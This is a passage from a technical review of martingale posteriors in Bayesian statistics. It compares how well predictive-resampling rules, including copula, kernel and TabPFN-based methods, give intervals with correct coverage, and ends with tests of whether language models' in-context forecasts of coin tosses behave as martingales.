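The link between gains and width is not peculiar to coins. Fortini and Petrone (2019), in *Quasi-Bayes properties of a procedure for sequential learning in mixture models*, derived it for a fast method that Michael Newton and colleagues had proposed for estimating the distribution of quantities that can't be measured without noise. Newton's rule uses its current estimate as the prior for the latest hidden value, applies Bayes' rule to the latest measurement, and moves the estimate a fraction αₙ of the way towards the result.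 Fortini and Petrone proved that the rule is c.i.d., so it has a posterior. In large samples, the posterior for the share of hidden values in any given set is approximately normal. Its mean is the current estimate, and its variance is

V × (αₙ₊₁² + αₙ₊₂² + αₙ₊₃² + …)

Here V is the expected squared difference between the current estimate of the share and the probability Bayes' rule would give after one more measurement. For a coin read without error, V is P(1 − P). The formula then gives standard deviations of 0.050 and 0.100 for the two sequences of gains, almost the same as the exact figures.

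Fortini and Petrone describe the gains as having a "dual role". The gains control how much the rule learns from each observation. They also control how quickly its forecasts settle, which determines the width of the intervals. These two roles can conflict badly when measurements are noisy.

Suppose a test for whether a person carries a gene variant is correct 60% of the time. After 100 readings, the estimated share of carriers is 0.5. The next person's probability of being a carrier is then 0.6 if they test positive and 0.4 if they test negative, so V is 0.1², or 0.01. With gains of 1/k, the posterior for the share has a standard deviation of 0.010. An error-free test would give 0.050, so the less accurate test produces the narrower posterior. With a uniform prior on the share and 50 positive readings, an ordinary Bayesian posterior would have a standard deviation of about 0.22.

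The posterior is so narrow because Newton's rule uses each reading to update the probability of being a carrier only for the person tested. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, a positive reading also raises the probability that the people tested earlier are carriers, so the estimate moves further. Both methods give the next reading a 0.5 probability of being positive, so scoring forecasts of that reading could not distinguish the methods, even though one standard deviation is more than twenty times the other.

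In their later review, Fortini and Petrone show how to estimate the width from the rule's past updates. Let Δₘ be the change in a forecast probability at observation m. Under some conditions on the updates, the posterior variance in large samples is approximately the average of m²Δₘ² over the n observations, divided by n. For coin forecasts that stay near 0.5, the average is about 0.25 with gains of 1/k and about 1 with gains of 2/k, which again gives standard deviations of 0.050 and 0.100 after 100 tosses. The formula uses the outcomes only through how far they moved the forecast, and doesn't measure whether the forecasts were good.

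Like de Finetti's theorem, the result holds with probability one only under the rule's own probabilities. Fortini and Petrone give the extreme case of a rule that never updates. Its forecasts have converged from the start, so its posterior has no width, even though the rule uses none of the data. They leave open which rules balance learning and convergence well enough to give intervals that contain the truth as often as they should.

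The same arithmetic helps explain why Fong and colleagues had to replace the copula rule's original gain, which forecast well but made the posterior too narrow. The copula rule smooths, so a new observation changes the forecast distribution less than it would change a plain count. With ρ = 0.8 and 100 observations, the original gain gives the probability of falling below the current median a posterior standard deviation of about 0.033, and the replacement gives about 0.066. The standard error from a plain count is 0.050.

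Fong and colleagues used scores to choose ρ but not the gain, so they relied on simulations to support the resulting posterior width. With 50 and then 200 values drawn from a known density, the copula posterior was about as wide as that of a Dirichlet process mixture, and the true density lay largely within the copula posterior's 95% intervals. They also say that a different gain may be more suitable for making Pₙ approach the true distribution. If so, the rule that forecasts best need not be the right one for simulating the rest of the population.

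### Forecasts of several outcomes at once

Forecasts of several outcomes together should reveal more about the posterior's width than one-step forecasts, which reveal little about it. Polson and Zantedeschi base a criticism of martingale posteriors on this. Under exchangeability, the probability that the next k components all fail is the posterior average of θᵏ, which is the kth moment of θ. Each further component therefore brings in one more moment, and Polson and Zantedeschi call this the moment hierarchy.

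A martingale condition on the estimate of θ fixes the mean of its limit but not the higher moments. In the example of four components with a mean failure rate of 0.1, the probability that all four fail rose from 0.0001 to about 0.00065 when the rate became uncertain. It could be much higher with the same mean. If there is a 10% chance that every component is defective and a 90% chance that none is, the probability that all four fail is 0.1, a thousand times the lowest figure. The c.i.d. condition doesn't narrow this range by itself, because it requires only that each future outcome, taken singly, has the same forecast, and it allows any amount of dependence between outcomes.

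Forecasting a run of tosses by multiplying the posterior mean by itself also worsens the expected score. After two heads in five tosses, a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior gives a probability of 0.186 that the next four tosses are all tails. Treating the chance of tails as exactly 7/12, the posterior mean, gives 0.116. Polson and Zantedeschi put the expected loss from this shortcut at 0.021 on the logarithmic score for the four-toss event, compared with 0.0026 for two tails in a row. At 0.021 per forecast, it would take about 140 such forecasts to build up odds of 20 to 1 against the shortcut.

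The error shrinks as data accumulate and the posterior narrows. Polson and Zantedeschi show that the absolute difference between the probabilities vanishes for blocks much shorter than the square root of the sample size. For rare events, the ratio can matter more. An engineer who designs a system to survive three failures out of four wants to know whether the chance of losing all four is one in ten thousand or one in fifteen hundred, even though the two differ by less than one in a thousand.

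How far does this count against martingale posteriors? A full predictive rule fixes the joint probability of any set of future outcomes, since one can multiply its successive forecasts. Suppose the forecast of a failure is 0.1 after 100 components. With gains of 1/k, the rule gives four failures in a row the probability

0.1 × 0.109 × 0.118 × 0.126 = 0.00016

and with gains of 2/k the probability is 0.00024. Neither answer is ambiguous. Polson and Zantedeschi accept this, and say that their results concern the abstract martingale condition and not implementations that go beyond it. They note that gains of 1/(n + c) lead to a Beta posterior, which fixes every moment. For most other gains they expect the posterior to have no convenient formula, so that analysts would have to simulate it. That is true of the whole distribution, but the variance formula for the coin rule holds for any gains,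 and the probability of a short run needs no simulation.

The criticism therefore applies only when someone specifies just a mean or a point estimate and then wants joint forecasts. It applies, for example, to an analyst who reports a failure rate of 0.1 without saying how the estimate would change. It also applies to anyone who thinks the martingale condition is enough to justify a particular width, since the condition allows gains of both 1/k and 2/k.

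Polson and Zantedeschi's formula equates the probability of a run with a posterior moment. This requires exchangeability, so the formula can fail for rules that are only c.i.d. With gains of 1/k after toss 100, the next two tosses are both heads with probability 0.2525, and so are any two later tosses. The excess over 0.25 is exactly the posterior variance. With gains of 2/k, the excess is 0.0050 for the next two tosses but 0.0098 for two tosses far in the future, and only the larger figure equals the posterior variance. In that case, a test based on pairs of tosses straight after the data would detect only about half of the posterior variance.

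### Tests that would reach further

An assessor could ask for the probability of a whole block of outcomes before any of them arrives. For a full predictive rule, this adds less than one might expect, because the log score of a sequence is the sum of the one-step scores. The main benefit is that it reveals when a forecaster has only a mean.

Block forecasts also let the assessor choose a summary that is sensitive to width. In the coin example, one such summary is the number of heads in tosses 101 to 200. All three forecasters expect 50 heads, but the standard deviation is 5.0 for the one who has stopped updating, 7.0 with gains of 1/k and 9.2 with gains of 2/k. A count of 75 would be very strong evidence against the first forecaster and fairly strong evidence against the other two, but most single counts would not settle which of the two sequences of gains is better.

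Finite populations allow a cleaner test, because the parameter eventually becomes known. Suppose 100 of the 200 patients in a trial have results so far, and 50 of those have recovered. The parameter is the share who recover among all 200. Its posterior standard deviation is 0.035 with gains of 1/k and 0.046 with gains of 2/k. The chance that the final share is at least 55%, which might decide whether the trial continues, is about 9% with gains of 1/k and 15% with gains of 2/k. Once the last patient's result is in, we can check whether the posterior interval contains the true share. The same check would work for a survey followed by a census, or for a company's estimate of faults in a batch that it later inspects in full.

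One completed trial still gives only one outcome, so the most informative test uses many similar problems. Suppose an assessor has many coins, each with a forecast of 0.5 after 100 tosses, and tosses each of them 100 times more. If gains of 1/k are right, their expected lead over gains of 2/k is about 0.067 per coin on the logarithmic score. About 45 coins, or 4,500 new tosses, are then enough for expected odds of 20 to 1, where a single coin would have needed nine billion. The posterior's width describes how much the long-run share of heads varies among coins with the same record, and only a collection of coins can show this directly. (Wang and colleagues run a version of this test on simulated datasets, where they know the true value.)

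Real problems are seldom as alike as coins from one mint, so someone has to judge whether, say, 45 drug trials are similar enough to pool. This is de Finetti's judgment of exchangeability, applied to problems instead of observations. An analyst with such a collection also has evidence about how θ varies between problems. A prior is supposed to contain that information, so the analyst could equally well use it to estimate a prior and apply Bayes' rule.

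Every such test stops after a finite number of tosses, which limits how much of the posterior's width it can check. With either sequence of gains, the updates between toss 100 and toss N account for about 1 − 100/N of the posterior variance. The rest comes from updates on later tosses, which have not been made. Following each coin to toss 200 therefore covers about half of the variance, and following it to toss 1,000 covers about 90%.

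## Whether the intervals are accurate in practice

In a simulation, researchers choose the true value of θ and can generate many datasets, so they can measure coverage directly as the share of datasets in which a 95% interval contains that value. Studies of martingale posteriors also report how well the rules predict held-out data and how long they take to run. A rule can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so it helps to look at each separately.

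### Prediction of held-out data

For each of four public datasets, Fong and colleagues fitted the copula rule and three other methods to a random half of the data, scored their forecasts of the other half, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the average log density per held-out case, where higher is better.

| Dataset (cases, variables) | Normal distribution | Kernel estimate | Dirichlet process mixture | Copula rule |
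|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (569, 26) | −17.8 | −25.6 | −33.4 | −13.0 |
| Ionosphere (351, 32) | −49.4 | −32.3 | −36.5 | −21.5 |
| Parkinson's (195, 16) | −14.3 | −15.6 | −25.7 | −9.9 |
| Wine (178, 13) | −16.1 | −15.7 | −22.8 | −14.6 |

The copula rule often predicted held-out data much better than the other methods. On the breast cancer data, the density it gave a typical held-out case was about 120 times that of the next best method.

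However, the Dirichlet process mixture was a weak baseline here. Markov chain Monte Carlo was too slow with so many variables, so Fong and colleagues used a variational approximation, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution. Their mixture also treated the variables as uncorrelated within each cluster. A single normal distribution that included the correlations outperformed it on three of the four datasets.

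The results were more mixed when the task was to predict one variable from several others. The main comparison was with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that puts a prior on the whole regression curve. Across eight datasets, the copula rule had the best average score on four, the Gaussian process on three and logistic regression on one. On two of its four, the copula rule's lead was about the size of the standard error. Its largest shortfall was on wine quality, where it scored −1.14, hardly better than a straight-line model, while the Gaussian process scored −0.50.

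These are good results for a general-purpose forecasting method. But they concern only the forecast Pₙ, which the copula rule produces before any resampling, so they don't test the posterior's width.

### Coverage of the copula and kernel rules

Fong and colleagues' simulated example is weak evidence about coverage. The copula rule's 95% bands mostly contained the true density, but they showed results for only one dataset of 50 values and one of 200, which is too few datasets to estimate a coverage rate at either size. They drew the data from a mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −2 with weight 0.8 and at 2 with weight 0.2. They also tuned the Dirichlet process mixture used for comparison until its average curve was as smooth as the copula rule's, which probably made the two methods' bands more alike.

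In a larger test, Battiston and Cappello generated 100 datasets at each of two sample sizes, drawing each dataset from a different random mixture distribution. For each dataset, they recorded the share of 100 points along the distribution at which the 95% band contained the true value. They tested their kernel rule, the copula rule, and a rule by Garelli and colleagues that forecasts with a mixture of normal distributions based on sample means and variances. The table gives medians over the datasets. "Error" is the average distance between the posterior mean and the truth.

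| Method | Points covered, n = 50 | Band width | Error | Points covered, n = 200 | Band width | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process mixture | 0.994 | 0.090 | 0.018 | 0.931 | 0.046 | 0.009 |
| Kernel rule, normal bumps | 0.831 | 0.092 | 0.020 | 0.769 | 0.044 | 0.011 |
| Kernel rule, uniform bumps | 0.700 | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.694 | 0.044 | 0.009 |
| Garelli and colleagues' rule | 0.572 | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.509 | 0.043 | 0.011 |
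| Copula rule | 0.500 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.541 | 0.040 | 0.013 |

In a typical dataset, the copula rule's band missed the truth at nearly half of the points. With 50 observations, the band was about 40% narrower than the Dirichlet process mixture's. With 200, it was only 13% narrower, but the centre was further from the truth and the coverage barely improved. Garelli and colleagues' rule did no better, although its bands were almost as wide as the mixture's. A band with a reasonable average width can still miss the truth if it is too narrow in some places or its centre is wrong.

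The share of points covered is only a rough measure of coverage, because intervals at neighbouring points tend to succeed or fail together and a median doesn't show the worst datasets. The Dirichlet process mixture also had an advantage because it is designed for mixture distributions like these, but the copula rule is designed for them too, and the gap between 0.54 and 0.93 seems too large to be explained by the roughness of the measure. Battiston and Cappello call the methods' performance comparable, which describes the errors and most of the widths much better than the coverage.

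It is unclear why the copula bands were so narrow. The gain that Fong and colleagues recommend should, if anything, widen them. Finding out would require repeating the test with several gains.

A regression study by the same authors shows the difference between prediction and coverage more clearly. They drew random curves from a Gaussian process, added noise, and gave each method 200 observations. With normal noise, the median results over 100 datasets were as follows.

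| Method | Points covered | Band width | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.94 | 0.73 | 1.05 |
| Kernel rule, uniform bumps | 0.94 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| Kernel rule, Laplace bumps | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.04 |
| Kernel rule, normal bumps | 0.78 | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| Garelli and colleagues' rule | 0.67 | 0.51 | 1.06 |
| Dirichlet process mixture | 0.34 | 0.38 | 1.15 |

The first five methods predict new outcomes almost equally well, with errors between 1.04 and 1.06, but their bands cover anywhere from 0.67 to 0.94 of the points on the curve. Most of the prediction error is noise that no method can remove, so differences in how well the methods estimate the curve hardly affect it. Someone who chose a method by prediction error alone could easily end up with bands that miss a third of the curve.

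The kernel rule did well here without a prior, even though the Gaussian process it was compared with had the right kind of model for the data. The Dirichlet process mixture, an ordinary Bayesian posterior, smoothed away the local features of the curves and had the worst coverage, which shows that intervals from Bayes' rule can be inaccurate when the prior is badly suited to the data.

### When theory guarantees coverage

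For an ordinary posterior in a regular parametric model, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem says that in large samples the posterior is approximately normal, centred on an efficient estimate such as the maximum likelihood estimate. Its variance matches that estimate's variance from sample to sample, so a 95% posterior interval contains the truth in about 95% of datasets. Fong and Yiu proved a version for parametric martingale posteriors, the kind that moves an estimate along the score. If the starting estimate θ̂ₙ converges to the true value θ*, then in large samples

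θ given the data is approximately normal with mean θ̂ₙ and variance 1/(n I(θ*))

where I is the Fisher information. The maximum likelihood estimate varies between samples by the same amount when the model is right. The intervals then have correct coverage, provided the rule uses steps of 1/m and divides the score by the information.

Fong and Yiu stress that the centre and width of the posterior come from separate choices. In ordinary Bayesian inference the likelihood determines both, but here the statistician chooses the centre and the rule sets the width regardless of that choice. Suppose somebody with normal data starts the simulation from the sample median instead of the mean. The median's sampling variance is about 1.57 times the mean's, but the posterior has the same width, so the 95% intervals cover the truth only about 88% of the time.

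Fong and Yiu tested how large a sample the theorem needs by simulating data from a two-dimensional normal distribution with a correlation of 0.99. They used 5,000 datasets for the martingale posterior and 500 for an ordinary posterior with weak priors. The table gives the percentage coverage of 95% intervals.

| Parameter | Martingale, n = 20 | Ordinary, n = 20 | Martingale, n = 100 | Ordinary, n = 100 | Martingale, n = 500 | Ordinary, n = 500 |
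|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.0 | 93.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Variance | 91.3 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Covariance | 90.0 | 95.2 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 93.6 |

The figures for the ordinary posterior have standard errors of up to 1.1 points, so the differences at 100 and 500 observations may be due to chance. At 20 observations the martingale posterior is too narrow. Its intervals for the variance average 1.20 in length, against 1.53 for the ordinary posterior, and its intervals for the covariance average 0.81, against 1.08.

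For the mean, the interval lengths are 0.86 and 0.92. The shorter is close to the textbook interval based on 1.96 standard errors, and the longer is close to the one based on Student's t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. A rule that simulates each new observation as if its current estimates were exact omits most of that allowance.

The shortfall can persist in larger samples if there are many parameters. Agnoletto and colleagues simulated regressions with 50 coefficients, 150 observations and a known noise level. When every forecast had the same variance, the recursive least squares intervals covered the true coefficients 93.6% of the time. When the forecasts included uncertainty in the coefficients, coverage was about 95% and the intervals were 8% wider. Leaving out that uncertainty made the posterior variance about 14% too small, compared with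 about 0.3% for a single mean estimated from 150 observations.

In this case, the corrected version is the ordinary Bayesian model, so its good coverage mainly confirms that the simulation works. Agnoletto and colleagues also proved that their posterior becomes normal in large samples, but they note that the theorem describes only the posterior and does not guarantee coverage.

The copula rule has no theorem of this kind, and the proof that its forecast approaches the true distribution doesn't apply to the gain used in resampling. Fong and colleagues expect the whole posterior to concentrate on the truth, but they did not prove this or establish the rate. Even a proof of concentration would not guarantee correct coverage, because a posterior that concentrates too quickly gives intervals that are too narrow.

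### When the model is wrong

Suppose an analyst models the hourly number of calls to a switchboard as Poisson, which forces the variance to equal the mean. The true mean is 4, but the calls come in bursts, so the variance is 12. With n hours of data, the sample mean has variance 12/n. The score rule draws its simulated counts from a Poisson distribution with variance 4, so its posterior for the mean has variance of about 4/n. The 95% intervals are then too short by a factor of 1.7 and cover the true mean only about 74% of the time.

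The ordinary Bayesian posterior from the same model would do equally badly in this example, but in general the two posteriors can differ. Fong and Yiu show that the martingale posterior's variance depends on the Fisher information, which is an average under the model, while the ordinary posterior's variance depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood averaged over the real data. When the model is wrong, neither variance usually equals the actual sampling variance of the estimate.

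Fong and Yiu suggest multiplying every step of the update by a constant a, which multiplies the posterior variance by a². For the switchboard, a = √3 would give intervals of the right width. With several parameters, a can be a matrix, so the analyst can correct each variance and correlation separately. The usual remedy in ordinary Bayesian inference, raising the likelihood to a power, can only rescale the whole posterior by one factor.

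This is useful, but the analyst needs a value for a, and the natural source is an estimate of the real sampling variance, such as the observed variance of the calls. The simulated calls still come from the wrong Poisson distribution, so the interval's width no longer follows from the analyst's forecasts. An interval corrected in this way would be hard to describe as uncertainty about missing data.

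The Bayesian bootstrap avoids the problem for a mean, because it simulates from the observed calls and its posterior variance is close to their variance divided by n. *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* uses this in its mixture of a parametric model and the empirical distribution. It chooses the model's weight by leaving out each observation in turn and scoring the forecast of it. The logarithmic score doesn't work for a forecast that is partly smooth and partly concentrated on the observed values, so the method uses the energy score,

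−2E|y − X| + E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome. Higher is better, and for a single variable this is the continuous ranked probability score multiplied by −2. If the model is wrong, the weight that a held-out part of the data selects for it tends to zero as the sample grows, and the method turns into the Bayesian bootstrap. In a small sample the wrong model can still keep a large weight.

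### Extremes and distant predictors

The Bayesian bootstrap has trouble estimating extreme percentiles because it never simulates a value above the largest observation. *Moment Martingale Posteriors* gives an example with seven observations from a skewed distribution whose true 95th percentile is 10.8. Nearly all of the posterior probability for that percentile falls on a single observation near 10.

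All seven observations fall below the true 95th percentile with probability 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, and the posterior interval then can't contain it. Coverage is therefore at most about 30%, whatever the shape of the distribution. It takes at least 59 observations to bring the chance of this particular failure below 5%.

A similar fault affects regression with the copula rule. Fong and colleagues describe a conditional version, which models only the outcome given the predictors, and a joint version, which models both. The conditional version draws future predictors from the observed ones, so the simulation never includes predictor values outside the data, and forecasts there hardly change. On 221 measurements from a laser-ranging experiment, the two versions had similar uncertainty in the middle of the data. At a predictor value far outside the data, the joint version's posterior was appropriately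 wide, but the conditional version's had no width.

Fong and colleagues report the fault themselves and found it again in a classification example. Drawing the future predictors from a smooth density helps, but not at points far enough from the data, where they recommend the joint version. But with many predictors the conditional version is faster and predicts better, so an analyst may have to give up some predictive accuracy to get believable intervals away from the data. Battiston and Cappello's kernel rule has the opposite weakness on the same measurements, with wide and bumpy estimates where there are no observations nearby.

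### Computing time

Speed is one of the main attractions of predictive resampling, since the simulations are independent and can run in parallel. The copula rule took 2.5 seconds on the galaxy data, including the time to choose ρ, which was a tenth of the time the Dirichlet process mixture took. On 111 days of ozone and solar radiation readings, the copula rule took 11 seconds and the mixture took 4 minutes.

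These ratios reflect the hardware as well as the method, because only the copula code ran on a graphics processor. The times also leave out the 10 to 20 seconds the copula code takes to compile on its first run, which would remove most of its speed advantage on the galaxy data but not on the air quality data. In the copula method's favor, draws from a Markov chain depend on one another, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent draws.

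Fong and Yiu's comparison is fairer, because both methods ran on the same processor and in the same programming language. In the two-dimensional normal example, the martingale posterior took 0.003 seconds per dataset at every sample size, while Markov chain Monte Carlo took 1.2 seconds with 20 observations and 14.7 seconds with 500. Fong and Yiu also fitted a regression with Student-t errors and 16 coefficients to data from a trial of 2,139 patients with HIV. Markov chain Monte Carlo took 132 seconds, resampling 50,000 further patients took 14 seconds, and resampling only 100 patients and then adding a normal draw took 0.03 seconds. The posteriors were very similar.

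In that last calculation, the 100 simulated patients account for only about 4% of the posterior variance, and the normal draw supplies the rest. Without that draw, the intervals would be about a fifth of the right width. With it, the result is nearly the standard large-sample approximation, a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate, which needs no resampling. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that Markov chain Monte Carlo was unnecessary for this dataset than that simulating patients helps. Resampling is more useful in small samples, where the posterior is skewed, as in Fong and Yiu's example with ten exponential observations.

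Other rules save less. Battiston and Cappello's kernel rule with normal bumps took 10.9 seconds for 50 observations, slightly longer than the Dirichlet process mixture, although it was about six times faster for 200. In one of their regression settings, the kernel rules took between four and six minutes and the Dirichlet process mixture took 23. The Gaussian process, an ordinary Bayesian method that doesn't need Markov chain Monte Carlo for this problem, took 0.06 seconds and covered the curve at least as well. (The programs were in different languages, which Battiston and Cappello warn complicates the comparison, but a factor of several thousand is hard to explain that way.)

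There is therefore some support for Rossell's concern that the need to compute quickly leaves few predictive rules to choose from. The fastest rules update a few numbers after each draw. The copula rule usually needs the density on a grid, which had 625 points for the two air quality variables. A grid with the same spacing for the 13 wine variables would need more than 10¹⁸ points.

Agnoletto and colleagues reduce computing time by drawing one sequence of future predictors and reusing it for every posterior draw, so the computer calculates the weight of each simulated outcome only once. In the regression with 50 coefficients, this cut the time for 10,000 draws from about 6 seconds to 0.08 seconds, with almost no effect on the intervals.

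### Comparisons still to be made

No one has yet tested the copula rule, the best-known smooth martingale posterior, by drawing thousands of datasets from one known distribution and counting how often the intervals for a median or a tail probability contain the true value. Varying the gain in such a test could also show whether the gain that forecasts best gives accurate intervals. Parametric rules need to be compared with the plain normal approximation, particularly for samples of 20 to 100 observations, where the two might differ enough to matter.

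The Bayesian methods used for comparison in these studies mostly had weak or default priors, which favours methods without a prior. Fong and Yiu acknowledge that a well-chosen prior is valuable in small samples. They leave to future work problems with many parameters relative to the data and hierarchical models, such as models of patients within hospitals, where they say Bayesian methods are arguably most useful.

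## Tabular and language models as predictive rules

Some neural networks can predict the next observation in a dataset they were not trained on. The user inputs the earlier observations, and the network returns probabilities for the next one while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context prediction. Large language models can also do it, for example by continuing a list of past coin tosses in a prompt. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, suggest that choosing such a model may be easier in practice than choosing a prior and a likelihood.

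Prior-data fitted networks learn to make predictions by training on simulated datasets. To train one for coins, a computer draws a probability of heads θ from a uniform prior, simulates tosses of a coin with that θ, and gives the network all but the last toss. It scores the network's forecast of the last toss with the logarithmic score, adjusts the network's weights, and repeats the process many times with new values of θ. Because the score is proper, no forecast does better on average than the Bayesian one, which here is Laplace's rule. A perfectly trained network would therefore make the same forecasts as Laplace's rule.

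TabPFN is a network of this kind for tables in which each row has some predictors and an outcome. Its developers trained it on tables simulated from a very large collection of models. TabPFN therefore has a prior, although nobody can write it down, and *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) stresses how closely the network's uncertainty depends on that prior. Analysts who use TabPFN accept its developers' prior instead of choosing their own.

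### Why a trained network can drift

A real network only approximates its Bayesian target. *TabCUQ* (2026) gives three reasons: the network can't represent every possible rule, its training data are finite, and the optimisation is imperfect. Training also scores each forecast separately and doesn't require the forecast after n rows to equal the average forecast after n + 1.

Small errors can build up during resampling. Suppose a network has learned Laplace's rule, except that it always makes heads 0.01 too probable. With a fair coin, this worsens the logarithmic score by about 0.0002 per toss, too little to notice. But when the network simulates tosses from its own forecasts, it produces slightly too many heads, and these raise its later forecasts. After 50 heads in 100 real tosses, the expected forecast rises by 0.018 over 500 simulated tosses and by 0.039 over 5,000, compared with a posterior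 standard deviation of only about 0.05. The expected rise at toss k is about 0.01/k, which shrinks too slowly for the rule to be even almost c.i.d.

Language models have a further problem because they read their input in order. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that shuffling a set of examples can change a model's predictions even when the order carries no information. TabPFN's design avoids this for the rows of a table.

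### Resampling with TabPFN

*TabMGP* uses TabPFN as the predictive rule. At each step of the simulation, it copies the predictors of a randomly chosen earlier row, as the Bayesian bootstrap would. It then draws the outcome from TabPFN's forecast, given those predictors and all the rows so far. The simulation usually runs for 500 steps. A linear or logistic regression fitted to the completed table gives one posterior draw of the coefficients, and the method takes 100 draws.

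The experiments cover 30 settings, 11 with simulated data and 19 with real datasets. In each setting, Ng and colleagues drew 100 small samples and counted how often a joint 95% region for all the coefficients contained the true values. For real data, the "true" values came from a regression on the full dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest coverage in each group.

| Settings | TabMGP | Bayesian bootstrap | Copula rule | Normal approximation |
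|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, simulated (7) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.46–0.66 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Linear, real (9) | 0.90–1.00 | 0.66–0.95 | 0.63–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Two categories, simulated (4) | 0.78–0.91 | 0.78–0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Two categories, real (8) | 0.87–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |
| More categories, real (2) | 0.93–0.97 | 0.68–0.79 | Not tested | 0.88–0.91 |

TabMGP's coverage was at least 0.90 in 26 of the 30 settings. The normal approximation, centred on the ordinary regression estimate, also had good coverage, but its regions were often much larger. In the simplest linear setting, with 20 observations and ten predictors, the normal approximation had a total variance of 1.31, compared with 0.45 for TabMGP.

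An ordinary Bayesian posterior did much worse in some settings, with coverage as low as 0.09, but that comparison is unfair. Its prior was the normal approximation itself, which already came from the data, so the posterior counted the data twice and had about half the variance it should have had. (A supplementary comparison uses a diffuse prior instead.)

TabMGP did worst on simulated binary outcomes. With 100 observations and 11 coefficients, its coverage fell to 0.78 in one setting, where the normal approximation reached 1.00. Stopping the simulation after 500 rows may be part of the reason. If TabPFN's updates shrink like 1/k, stopping there leaves out about a sixth of the posterior variance. That alone would reduce the coverage of a joint region for 11 coefficients from 0.95 to about 0.87. But the Bayesian bootstrap, which ran for 2,000 steps, had no better coverage in that setting.

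Ng and colleagues also checked the almost-c.i.d. condition on a small classification problem. The total drift kept growing through 1,100 rows instead of levelling off, although they suspect that rounding errors in the network's output contributed. The regression coefficients still settled, within 500 steps in most settings and by 1,000 in the slower ones, so Ng and colleagues conclude that the known conditions are stricter than necessary.

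This is reasonable if the question is only whether a limit exists. However, a simulation can drift before it settles, as it does under the rule heads²/(heads² + tails²). The coverage results are better evidence for TabMGP because they would reveal such drift. They apply to the second version of TabPFN, which was trained only on simulated tables. Later versions were also trained on real ones.

### Using the network only for the first forecast

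*Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) avoids the drift by using the network only once. The method fixes the predictors at a value x, takes the network's forecast of the outcome there, and updates that forecast with the copula rule, which is a martingale by construction. Computing the intervals for all test cases in a dataset took 5 to 21 seconds.

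On eight public datasets, Nagler and Rügamer's 90% intervals for the 90th percentile of the outcome had coverage between 0.79 and 0.99 with TabPFN, and between 0.72 and 0.91 with a similar network, TabICL. Efron's bootstrap with TabPFN had coverage between 0.57 and 0.90. The true percentiles are unknown, so Nagler and Rügamer measured coverage against the predictions of a separate network fitted to the other 80% of the data. This comparison would miss any error that both fits share.

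The width of these intervals comes from the gain, which is

αᵢ = (2/(i + 1))^β, with β = 1/2 + 2/(1.1d + 4)

where d is the number of predictors. With ten predictors and 200 observations, the gain starts at 0.054, compared with 0.010 if β were 1. By the variance formula for the coin rule, which this version of the copula rule nearly follows, the probability of an outcome below the current median then has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.47 after endless simulation. With β = 1 it would be 0.07, and the largest possible value is 0.5.

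Nagler and Rügamer chose the larger gain because estimates that depend on many predictors converge slowly, and they found that β = 1 led to severe undercoverage. But the interval's width still comes from a formula in d and n, not from what TabPFN has learned about the data. Adding an irrelevant predictor widens the interval even if the network does not use it, and in their simulations the intervals for the median were too wide when some predictors were irrelevant.

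*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) calculates the width from TabPFN's own forecasts. It shuffles the table's rows, runs TabPFN on more and more of them, and measures how much each new row changes the forecast. Like Fortini and Petrone's estimate from a rule's past updates, this method needs no simulated future data but doesn't test the forecasts.

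### Language models and coin tosses

In 2024 several researchers were arguing that language models perform approximate Bayesian inference when they learn from examples in a prompt. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this claim using the martingale property. They imagined a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the model's average forecast for patient 100 differs from its forecast for patient 51, the projected result depends on the order in which the model fills in the patients, even though that order is arbitrary.

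Falck and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The prompts contained coin tosses, numbers from a normal distribution, or short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease. Each model continued the list many times. The researchers then checked whether the average simulated value stayed the same at every later position, and whether changes between later positions were unrelated to the value just before them. To allow for chance, they ran the same checks on simulations from an ordinary Bayesian model.

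After 50 real tosses, most models passed when they simulated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common over 100 simulated tosses. Falck and colleagues suggest that at each step a model has some chance of no longer treating the list as coin tosses. If that chance is 1%, this happens in 22% of 25-toss runs and 63% of 100-toss runs. A small, steady drift is also harder to detect in a short run. With normally distributed data, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short runs, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient descriptions.

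They also measured the spread of the estimates from the simulated tosses, using a fair coin and short runs, the one setting where all the models they compared roughly passed. In a Bayesian model the spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it was given few tosses. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian spread. So some models had the wrong amount of uncertainty even where the forecasts barely drifted.

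These models are now several generations old, so the results say little about how much current models drift.

### Language models and repeated answers

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions rather than lists of coin tosses, which people rarely ask language models to continue. The model answers the same question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in the prompt. At each step, Kim and colleagues record the probability the model gives each option, and they test whether these probabilities form a martingale.

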